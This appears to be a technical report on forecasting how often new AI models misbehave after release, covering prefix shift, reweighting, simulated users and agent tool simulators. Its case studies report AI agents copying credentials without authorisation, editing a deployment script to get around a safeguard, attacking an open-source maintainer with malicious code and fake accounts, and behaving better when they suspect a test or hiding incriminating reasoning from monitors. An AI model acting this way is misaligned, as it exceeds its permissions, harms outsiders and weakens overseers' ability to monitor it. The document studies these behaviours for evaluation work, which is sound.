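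The direction of prefix shift at one release appears to be a poor predictor of its direction at the next. GPT-5.1's simulated rate for hate was 20.2 per 100,000 on GPT-5's conversations and 37.9 on its own, so prefix shift made the forecast too low. At the next release it made the forecast too high, with GPT-5.2 at 27.6 on GPT-5.1's conversations and 14.3 on its own. The shift changed direction between the two releases in seven of the nine categories of disallowed content. Some of the reversals are small enough to be noise, and changes to the test software may have contributed. Even so, correcting the GPT-5.2 forecasts by the shift seen at GPT-5.1 would have moved most of them the wrong way.

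Past shifts are more useful as a margin of error. If prefix shift has changed a behaviour's rate by up to a factor of two in either direction, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 becomes a range of 10 to 40. But a few releases can't establish a maximum. With three past releases, and no reason to expect the next to be different, the next shift has a one-in-four chance of being the largest of the four.

A developer can test part of the assumption by running the candidate on conversations from two earlier models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this would mean comparing its behaviour in conversations begun by GPT-5.4 with its behaviour in those begun by GPT-5.5. If a misbehaviour is equally common in both sets, the candidate is probably not very sensitive to the kinds of change that occurred between those two deployments. If the rates differ by a factor of three, the forecast for that behaviour should have a wide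 margin of error, regardless of what happened at earlier releases.

### Trying the model on some users first

The only way to get the candidate's own conversations before a full release is to let some people use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, describes a live trial and an offline test that gave different results when OpenAI was about to replace ChatGPT's everyday model with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In test conversations with a simulated user designed to provoke failures, the share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7 per cent for the old model to 90.1 per cent for the new one. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on this subject during online experiments, and said it would investigate the difference.

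Both results could be right, since the offline test consists of unusually difficult conversations. In the trial, people respond to the new model's own words over many turns, so there is no borrowed history. But a trial must be very large to measure rare behaviours. GPT-5.4's real rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 turns. At that rate, and by the funnel's standard, a trial would need about 300,000 replies from each model to detect even a doubling. A trial also exposes real people to the behaviour it is meant to detect, which limits how early and how widely a developer can use it for the most serious behaviours.

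## Reducing the shift: reweighting old conversations or generating new ones

Developers who expect prefix shift can try to correct for it before release. They can give some old conversations more weight than others, so that the whole set resembles the new model's traffic. Or they can discard the old assistant turns and generate new conversations between the new model and another language model playing the user.

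### Weighting the old conversations

Weighting each old prefix by its density ratio would remove the error from prefix shift, except for contexts the old logs lack. If the users' factors cancel, as they do when the same people ask the same opening questions and answer the same text alike, only the assistant's turns remain:

w(h) = [X(a₁ | u₁) / Y(a₁ | u₁)] × [X(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) / Y(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂)] × … × [X(aₙ₋₁ | …) / Y(aₙ₋₁ | …)]

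To get these probabilities, the developer runs the logged text through both models and records the probability each gives to every successive word. The candidate then writes its reply, and the grader scores it g = 1 if it is bad and 0 if not. The weighted forecast is the sum of w × g over all prefixes, divided by the sum of w. The new reply needs no weight of its own because the candidate wrote it.

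In the earlier example, histories with an invented tool result rose from 2 to 6 per cent of the total. Correct weights would average 3 for those histories and 0.96 for the rest, raising the forecast from 59 to the true rate of 77 per 100,000.

The weights also correct for some of what users do. If the new chatbot is less likely to offer a search, the tenant's "yes, please" gets less weight, even though the formula has no term for the tenant. The weights can also account for a change of system prompt, since the developer can calculate X's probabilities under the new instructions and Y's under the old ones.

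However, the weights can't correct for a new mix of users and tasks, or for users who react differently to the new model, because the assistant's turns don't show either change.

The probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Companies often don't provide them to outsiders who use a model through an API. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on existing data, addresses this problem. If a model reasons before it replies, even its developer has difficulty, because the probability of the visible reply is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and the log contains only one. The developer can use the probability of the reasoning and the reply together, but that makes the weights vary more.

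### Why the weights fail on long histories

If the logarithm of each turn's ratio has a variance of 1, a logged reply is typically about 2.7 times more or less likely under one model than under the other. If the turns are also independent, the variances add, so the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 5 after five turns. The weights must still average 1. If their logarithms are normally distributed, a typical prefix has a weight of only 0.08, and a few prefixes with huge weights bring the average up to 1.

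The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size, as a share of the real sample, equals 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, as above, this share is e^(−v), where v is the variance of those logarithms.

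| Earlier assistant turns | Effective share of the sample | Effective size of 200,000 prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73,600 |
| 2 | 14% | 27,100 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1,350 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9 |

A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear on average 20 times in the full sample but only 0.13 times in 1,350 conversations, so the weighted forecast would be mostly noise. This problem is known as the "curse of the horizon", a term used in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models.

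A variance of 1 per turn is probably too low. If two models' probabilities for each word differ by about 10 per cent, independently from word to word, a 300-word reply has a variance of 3, and a single turn reduces the effective sample to 5 per cent of the actual one.

Measurements on language models are no better. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to estimate how other models and prompts would perform from the replies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to 4,961 prompts. For the other models, the raw effective sample was below 1 per cent of the actual sample, even though each conversation had only one reply to weight.

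They also included an exact copy of the original model, for which every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample was only 26 per cent. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the probabilities they calculated afterwards didn't match those the model had used when writing. By the formula above, that share corresponds to a variance of 1.3 per turn from scoring errors alone. A developer with direct access to its models should be able to reduce these errors, but it would need to run the same check first.

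Differences in decisions, like differences in wording, can leave a few records with most of the weight. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a language model's treatment choices on the records of 500 patients who had been treated by clinicians. After reweighting, the effective sample size was 2.1 patients, and one patient carried 63 per cent of the total weight.

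### Remedies from off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data another policy collected, has several ways to control the weights, the simplest of which is to cap them. In the example with invented tool results, capping the weights at 2 would give a forecast of 68 instead of 77, which is closer than the unweighted 59 but still too low. Capping makes the estimate steadier but leaves part of the shift uncorrected, and it most affects the prefixes that will become much more common.

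Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed per-decision weights in 2000. A score given midway through a sequence can't depend on later actions, so its weight includes only the ratios up to that point. The prefix weights above already have this property because they stop at the cut. A developer can still apply the idea by forecasting results separately for each conversation length and then combining them. This keeps the extreme weights of ten-turn histories from overwhelming the usable weights of short ones, but the developer has to assume the mix of lengths will stay the same.

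#### Doubly robust estimates

Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li's 2011 work on doubly robust estimates combines the weights with a prediction. Take prefixes with one earlier assistant turn, and assume that every user sends a second message. Let q(u₁, a₁) be a prediction, learned from the logs, of how often the candidate's next reply will be bad after that opening. The estimate is

average of q(u₁, candidate's own first reply) + average of w × [g − q(u₁, logged first reply)]

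The first average uses the old opening messages with new first replies, and the second uses the logged prefixes to correct errors in q. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the prediction or the weights are right.

Suppose the old chatbot's first reply offers a search in 30 per cent of conversations and the new one's in 10 per cent. In its second reply, the new chatbot lies about its tools in 600 of every 100,000 conversations after an offer, and in 50 of every 100,000 otherwise. An unweighted forecast gives 0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 50 = 215 per 100,000, while the true rate is 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 50 = 105. If q wrongly predicts 400 after an offer, the first average is 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 50 = 85. The correction multiplies q's error of 200 by the weight of 0.1/0.3 = ⅓ and by the 0.3 share of old conversations with an offer. This adds 20, for a total of 105.

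The method reduces noise because the weights multiply only the errors in q, which are small if q predicts well. But rare misbehaviour is hard to predict. If 20 of 200,000 replies are bad, q will be close to zero nearly everywhere, and each of the 20 will still enter the correction at almost its full weight. Having the candidate answer each prefix many times would measure its risk on that prefix more accurately, but the weights would remain just as uneven.

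In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the doubly robust estimate ranked pairs of models correctly 94.1 per cent of the time. Generating fresh replies and scoring them did slightly better, at 94.4 per cent. Estimates that relied on the old replies alone were right 47 per cent of the time, about chance, even after the researchers had smoothed the weights and raised the effective sample above 80 per cent. Smoothing could not make up for having so few logged replies like those the other models usually write.

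Deployment simulation already generates a new final reply, so it avoids this problem for that turn. Generating new replies for earlier turns would also require new responses from the user.

#### Weights on states

In 2018, Qiang Liu and colleagues proposed weighting the situation a sequence has reached instead of every step that led there. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. If two players reach that position equally often, its weight is 1, even if they get there by different moves. In a conversation, the situation is the whole transcript, and almost no transcript occurs twice, so the method can work only if we group similar transcripts.

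Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, used the language model RoBERTa to do the grouping. Their method, ENIGMA, learns a weight for each point in a conversation without knowing the probabilities of the old systems' replies. It looks for weights that make the weighted frequency of each point match how often the new system's replies would lead there from the weighted points before it.

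ENIGMA was tested on 24 systems for booking flights. Twenty people held five conversations with each system, and ENIGMA estimated each system's score from the other 23 systems' conversations. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the people's results, compared with 0.73 for a simulated customer. Among the better systems, which are harder to tell apart, the correlation was 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

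In a second test, on 29 systems for casual conversation, the average correlation was 0.97. It fell to 0.65 when Jiang and colleagues left out conversations from systems similar to the one being evaluated. They stress that no off-policy method can be accurate where the density ratio is very large. For instance, they could not use recordings of human booking agents, because people almost always book the right ticket, so the recordings barely cover a program's failures.

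ENIGMA's results are for average scores, and a high correlation shows that it ranks systems well, which is easier than estimating a rate of 10 per 100,000. But ENIGMA did best when the systems were similar, as successive models from one company are likely to be.

#### Weighting a few choices instead of the wording

Another way to limit the weights is to ignore most differences between replies. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each of a health coach's turns as a choice of tool and style, ignoring the wording. At most 0.29 per cent of its weights exceeded the cap of 50. The study had only 23 sessions, and it evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation.

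A developer could do something similar with the features it expects to matter, such as whether a reply offers a search or contains an invented result. It can have the new model rewrite each earlier turn of the old conversations to measure how often that model offers a search. If the old model does so in 30 per cent of replies and the new one in 10 per cent, replies with an offer get a weight of 1/3 and the rest get 9/7, and the effective sample after one turn is 84 per cent of the original. After five independent turns it is still 42 per cent, so 200,000 prefixes count as about 84,000 instead of 1,350.

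The correction covers only the features the developer chose. If the new model also words its offers in a way that leads to more trouble, the weights won't correct for that. In a forecast of lying about tools, a few well-chosen features could still remove much of the error, and the developer can see exactly which assumption it is making.

### Letting the new model talk to a simulated user

The alternative to weighting is to restart each conversation from its real opening message. The candidate answers that message, and another language model writes the user's next one. The developer can give this simulated user a summary of what the real person wanted, drawn from the old log. After several exchanges, the history contains the candidate's own replies instead of the earlier model's.

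Generating new conversations removes the shift caused by the old model's replies but introduces another, because a substitute replaces the real user after the opening message. In the formula for a conversation's probability, the assistant's factors are now correct, but the user's are wrong from the second user message on. These errors multiply over the turns as the assistant's did, and nobody can calculate them because we don't know the probability that a real person would write a given message.

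#### How far simulated users depart from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Most of the simulated users made the tasks easier than people did.

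The simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than people did. Only 1 per cent of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's messages. 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. On an index of overall similarity to the human participants, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more human, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

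Simulated users' excess politeness probably matters more when testing for misbehaviour than when testing whether a model can book flights. A model may be most likely to insult someone who has insulted it, or to invent a result for someone who keeps demanding one. Tests with simulated users who rarely do either would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in these ways. The human participants were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

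The gap between real and simulated users is also large in ordinary chats. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users. They had a language model describe each user's behavior, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how real and simulated users were distributed among them using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

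| Comparison | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with real users | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 with real users | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with real users | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Larger models were not reliably better at simulating users. In coding, an 8-billion-parameter Llama came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter version. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed the gap between simulated and real users.

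Part of that gap may come from the difference in models rather than from flaws in the simulators. The real users had been talking to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5, a much newer model. Real people might also have behaved differently with Qwen3.5, which is the same shift that affects deployment simulation.

A good rating from an automated judge doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools, a judge gave simulated users a score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772. The simulated users wrote and cooperated more, and the judge's criteria rewarded long, coherent exchanges.

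*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. This is compatible with the other results, because a simulator can be good enough to show which of two assistants is more helpful even if it makes both look better than they are. Forecasting misbehaviour, however, requires estimating the actual rate, which often depends on the few users who behave unusually.

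#### OpenAI's mental-health tests

OpenAI uses simulated users to make conversations harder than average. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which an adversarial simulated user adapts to the model's replies. The model writes every assistant turn, so the graders check all of them, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last. These tests can reveal a model that gives in gradually. Testing a single reply to an old prefix would reveal this only if the old model had already started to give in.

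The share of acceptable messages on emotional reliance was 99.5 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant and 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fall that was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in unacceptable messages of this kind during online experiments with real users.

A failure rate of 3.7 per cent is 3,700 per 100,000 messages, more than a hundred times the rate at which GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in real traffic (32.1 per 100,000). The models and graders differ, but a gap this large shows that these conversations are far from ordinary use.

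### Why simulating more turns did not help OpenAI

OpenAI found that simulating extra turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. This is the most direct evidence on whether generating histories is worthwhile, but it is reported in only one sentence. Williams and colleagues do not say how many turns they simulated, what wrote the user's messages, or whether the conversations began from the first message or continued an old prefix. They also give no sample size, error figures or list of behaviours.

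One explanation is that even perfect histories would have left most of the error, if prefix shift was small for most behaviours and environment error caused the largest misses. Extra turns could also have increased the environment error, since each one passes through the same imperfect software and may add another unrealistic tool result.

The simulated users may equally have cancelled the benefit. Suppose the old histories make a forecast 1.5× too low, and overly polite simulated users would also make it 1.5× too low. Replacing the old histories with simulated conversations would then leave the forecast unchanged, even though the old model's turns had affected it.

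The design could also matter, because adding two new exchanges to a conversation that already has ten leaves a history written mostly by the old model. A small trial could have missed a real improvement. In 20,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 appears about twice, too few to distinguish an error of 2× from one of 1.3×. An average over many behaviours could also hide an improvement for one that depends heavily on earlier turns, such as lying about tools.

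The finding is a fair reason to start with one reply per prefix, which takes less compute and uses only real user messages, but it is weak evidence that the old model's turns don't matter.

OpenAI could test this with models it has already released by having GPT-5.4 reply to three sets of histories in the same software: real conversations with GPT-5.2, real conversations with GPT-5.4, and conversations between GPT-5.4 and a simulated user. Generating histories would have reduced the shift if the rates of each behaviour on the simulated set were closer than those on the GPT-5.2 set to the rates on GPT-5.4's real conversations. Reporting the result for each behaviour would show where generating histories is worth the extra cost.

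### Conversations from a limited release

A limited release is another source of histories that the new model helped to write. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. Its staff first used the model as a coding agent during a restricted internal deployment. The public release then began with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI's *A new generation of intelligence* promised paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days".

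Early users are seldom typical. A developer who studies staff who write code all day will learn little about tenants trying to recover a deposit. If other users get access only a few days after the first organisations, the developer also has little time to analyse what those organisations did.

The developer can use even a release too small to measure rare misbehaviour to see how the histories are changing, because measuring that change takes far fewer conversations. If 60 of 1,000 early conversations contain an invented tool result, the true share is probably between 4.5 and 7.5 per cent. The developer can combine this range with the candidate's misbehaviour rates after each kind of history, measured on hundreds of thousands of old prefixes. In the earlier example, the forecast would move from 59 per 100,000 to between 70 and 84, which includes the true rate of 77.

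The developer could give the old model to a random half of the early users over the same days, so that their unusual tasks don't distort the result. The difference between the two halves would then come from the models, and the developer could apply it to the old model's ordinary traffic. This assumes the new model changes early users' conversations about as much as it will change everyone else's.

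## Agents with tools: when the old model also shaped the files and systems

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other services, and it reads each result before choosing the next step. A session in OpenAI's Codex can include hundreds of these tool calls. By the time a tester cuts the session, the old model has added to the transcript and changed the computers it worked on.

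OpenAI describes a case from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The user had asked the model to keep a pipeline running, but a remote job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote host, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them.

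Suppose the user had then asked for the job to run faster, and a tester cut the session there to test a successor. The successor would receive a transcript in which the assistant copied the tokens, and a host that still has them, so it could use them for something else without searching for them. A more careful model would not have put the tokens there, so after its release it would seldom work on such a host.

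### Why the two errors become entangled

In a chat, the chance of misbehaviour depends on the prefix h. For an agent it also depends on z, the state of the files and services when the new model takes over, so m(h) becomes m(h, z). Prefix shift therefore also includes any difference between the state the old model leaves behind and the state the new model would have left.

Rebuilding the host exactly, tokens included, removes the environment error. But the prefix shift remains in full, because the old model partly shaped that host. A tester could delete the tokens to make the host look more like one the successor would have left, but then the transcript and the machine would no longer match. The successor might find that a file it had apparently just copied was missing. That almost never happens in production, so the tester would have replaced prefix shift with environment error.

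Some of the old model's work belongs in the test, however. A codebase, unlike a chat history, carries over from one model to the next, so the new model will work on its predecessor's code from the day of release. Because its own edits then accumulate, a forecast based on inherited code may be more accurate for the first weeks than for later months. Changes made within a session, like the copied tokens, are different, because after release the new model will have made those itself.

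Agents also have an advantage over chatbots because they can check some of the claims they inherit. A coding agent that inherits the claim "all tests pass" can run the tests, whereas the tenant's chatbot could not tell from the text whether its predecessor had looked up the deposit rule. The experiments with planted errors in text may therefore overstate how much a false claim would mislead an agent, provided that the tests run in the simulation as they would in reality.

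### What the tool simulator works from

Rebuilding everything a session touched is often infeasible, so Williams and colleagues rely on the tool simulator, the language model that generates tool results in place of live systems, and give it four aids.

The first is the original trajectory, the record of what the old model did and what its tools returned. If the new model makes the same call, the simulator can return the same result. If it makes a similar one, such as asking for fifty lines of a log instead of a hundred, the simulator can work out a plausible result. The record also lets the simulator repeat failures from the original session, such as a service that was briefly down. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

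This aid helps less when the new model does something the old one did not. If the old model had stopped and told the user when it could not read the cloud files, the record would contain nothing about the credential caches. If the new model then looked there, the simulator would have to make up what it found. The forecast of misuse would be too low if the simulator returned an empty folder, because the model would have no token to misuse, and too high if it supplied working tokens too readily.

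The second aid handles many of these departures. The simulator gets a container, an isolated copy of the codebase as it stood at that point in the session, including files the user had not yet added to version control. When a command needs no network or outside service, the simulator can run it there and return the real output, so the new model can search the code or run the tests in an order the old model never tried. Williams and colleagues suggest doing the same with files in tasks other than coding.

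For anything beyond the container, the simulator can consult a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. These examples show what a tool's output normally looks like, including its error messages, but not what the tool would have returned in this session.

Finally, the simulator has read-only access to network services and to connectors, the links through which an agent reaches systems such as a company's messages or documents. It can look up what a request would probably have returned, though the service may have changed since the original session. It can't make changes, so if the new model deletes a file from cloud storage, the simulator has to report that the deletion worked and leave the file out of every later listing, even though the file is still there.

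A simulator that relies on the original trajectory complicates the three-way comparison that separated prefix shift from environment error for ChatGPT. That comparison assumes the test environment is equally accurate whichever prefixes the model continues. But this simulator is more accurate when a model continues its own sessions, because the model is more likely to repeat calls already in the record.

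Suppose the simulator handles familiar calls perfectly but halves the rate of misbehaviour on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar calls make up 10 per cent of the total when a model continues its own sessions and 40 per cent when it continues its predecessor's. If misbehaviour would otherwise be equally common on both kinds of call, the simulated rate is 95 per cent of the true rate in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. The difference would look like a prefix shift of about 1.2×, although the simulator caused all of it. The real distortion could be larger, since a model that gets round a restriction is usually doing something its predecessor didn't.

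### How realistic the simulated sessions are

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. They sampled these uniformly from the sessions for which they had the full state of the code. Sessions that relied heavily on remote machines or other outside systems are probably harder to reconstruct, so the sample may include too few of the sessions where an agent could do the most damage.

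In the main test, GPT-5.5 wrote a new final turn for sessions that GPT-5.4 had completed, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the shared history followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated ending half the time.

The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of pairs without the aids and in 49.5 per cent with all four. Every aid the team tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits added up.

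The rise shows that the aids removed signs the judge had been using. It is weaker evidence that the sessions were realistic in every way that matters. The team had used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions alternately over eight rounds, so the simulator may do less well against a different judge. An average near 50 per cent can also hide large differences between sessions. The judge would still score 50 per cent if it spotted every fake in half the sessions and mistook every fake for the real ending in the rest.

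Even plausible simulated results can change an agent's behaviour. If simulated commands succeed slightly too often, they might fool the judge while removing the failures that tempt an agent to break rules. The same-model control tests for this more directly. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, each category of misaligned behaviour was about as common as in real internal use.

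This result is encouraging after the large errors in ChatGPT, but it comes from the easier case, in which the replying model also made the original tool calls. Williams and colleagues plot forecasts for GPT-5.5 beside these rates, but they don't include the real GPT-5.5 rates, which would test the harder case.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending in 42 per cent of pairs and was right in the other 58 per cent. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the judge, and a more capable judge may be better at spotting simulated endings, so this result doesn't show that the simulator had got worse since the earlier test.

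### Giving both models the same histories

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike its ChatGPT forecast, drew its prefixes from staff sessions with two models, GPT-5.5 and a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 and the finished GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every prefix. A monitor, another language model, read each new turn and the reasoning of the model that wrote it, then rated any misalignment from 0 to 4.

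OpenAI focuses on severity 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen GPT-5.6 Sol act at that level.

If the test used only GPT-5.5's sessions, GPT-5.5 would always continue work in its own style, while GPT-5.6 Sol would always take over from another model. The mixture makes the comparison less one-sided because each model continues some sessions that it, or a close relative, began. It also brings in situations the newer model creates, including the files it leaves behind, that might never appear in GPT-5.5's sessions. The correction is partial because the pre-final version may have behaved differently from the finished one, and OpenAI doesn't give the proportions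 of the mixture.

An invented example shows how the mix of histories affects the results. Suppose an earlier turn has left a usable credential within reach in 2 per cent of the old model's histories and 6 per cent of the new model's. When a credential is within reach, the old model misbehaves in 500 of every 100,000 turns and the new model in 1,500. Otherwise, both misbehave in 50 of every 100,000.

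| Histories used in the test | New model per 100,000 turns | Old model per 100,000 turns | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue the old model's | 79 | 59 | 1.3× |
| Both continue an equal mixture | 108 | 68 | 1.6× |
| Both continue the new model's | 137 | 77 | 1.8× |
| Each continues its own | 137 | 59 | 2.3× |

The last row shows the change that users would see. The mixture gets closer to it than the old model's histories do, but no shared set of histories can match it here, because giving both models the same histories leaves out that the new model creates three times as many risky ones.

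OpenAI leaves this out deliberately. It describes the method as a way to estimate the models' relative tendencies without the shifts that affect rates in real use. To forecast what its staff will experience, OpenAI could also split the results by source and compare GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer sessions with GPT-5.5 on its own sessions. The two sets would still differ in users and tasks.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". In real use, the model also shapes its own histories and files, so the match suggests that this effect was either small or offset by something else, such as a change in the tasks people gave the model.

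The match is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents across a change of model, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for the increase seen in real use. The two measurements also share weaknesses. Both rely on OpenAI's automated monitoring for misalignment, so a tendency to judge one model more harshly could appear in both. Some of the test prefixes also came from internal use of an early version of the same model.

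OpenAI suspects the increase comes partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. System prompts that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. Customers who use lower settings and different instructions might therefore see a smaller change.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

In September 2026, OpenAI repeated the paired comparison with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past Codex tasks. Each task included at least one tool call and had a workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct. Both models ran in the production version of the Codex software, each with its own system prompt.

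| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73). By the noise formula used for the ChatGPT forecasts, these counts are compatible with a true reduction of about 35 to 67 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

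OpenAI says only that "multiple models" produced the original sessions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them and Astra was not, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes continued its own work, while Astra always continued another model's. Splitting the results by source model would show whether Astra's advantage holds in each group. It might also help explain the credential searches, which could be more common where an earlier model had already started looking.

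Astra's awareness of testing is a more serious problem, because it may have improved Astra's behaviour. Astra showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. Other models wrote those sessions, so the difference could come from Astra or from the simulation. Astra is the likelier cause, because OpenAI also measured metagaming and found almost identical rates in production and simulation.

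When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severity 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Expressed suspicion of a test therefore doesn't explain the result on those tasks, though it could have hidden misbehaviour in the others. To account for the whole difference of 39 flags, suspicion would need to have stopped Astra from misbehaving in 39 of the roughly 5,200 tasks where it showed awareness, or 0.75 per cent. That is more than five times GPT-5.6 Sol's average flag rate, and is possible only if Astra's suspicions were concentrated in the riskiest tasks.

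This calculation covers only suspicions that Astra wrote down. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. The monitor relies on that reasoning to identify misalignment, so flags could have fallen partly because the reasoning reveals less. This is a bigger concern for deception and concealed uncertainty than for deleted data or disabled safeguards, which usually show in the model's actions.

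The two models ranked the other way round in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises in which every tool result was simulated, and counted supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people use. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out forbidden attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

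Both results can be correct, because a model can become safer on average and more dangerous in one rare situation. OpenAI's simulation averages over ordinary staff work, and hacking exercises in which several attempts have already failed are a tiny part of that. But AISI's figure for Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that a model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual, while one that believes its targets are imaginary may behave worse. The first effect would make OpenAI's count for Astra too low, and the second would make AISI's too high.

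The Codex simulation also stops after one turn, which leaves out more for an agent than for a chatbot. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception and tried to deploy. The simulation counts this as one flag, but in a real codebase the exception could remain after the session ended and weaken the safeguard for later sessions.

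### Newer models that inherit an attack

AISI has also run an experiment in which newer models took over from a model that had misbehaved. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real open-source project unrelated to its task. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

Järviniemi and colleagues had several models resume the task from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. The models started from a summary rather than the full transcript. Long agent sessions exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The researchers compacted Mythos 5's transcript in the same way, then edited the summary. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results, based on the original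 transcripts.

The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently continued the attack under conditions where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

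Three of those five models almost never delivered harmful code to an outsider in AISI's broader set of 100 simulated scenarios. GPT-5.5 did so in no runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5 in 1 per cent. Those scenarios also began with a summary of earlier work, but the summary described failed attempts at the assigned exercise, and the model had to choose and prepare any attack on an outsider itself.

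The two experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't precisely measure the effect of the inherited history. The models' reasoning suggests that the results differed partly because much of the practical work in the replay was already done. When GPT-5.5 held back in the broader set, it mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. In the replay, Mythos 5 had already chosen a target and was ready to submit the code.

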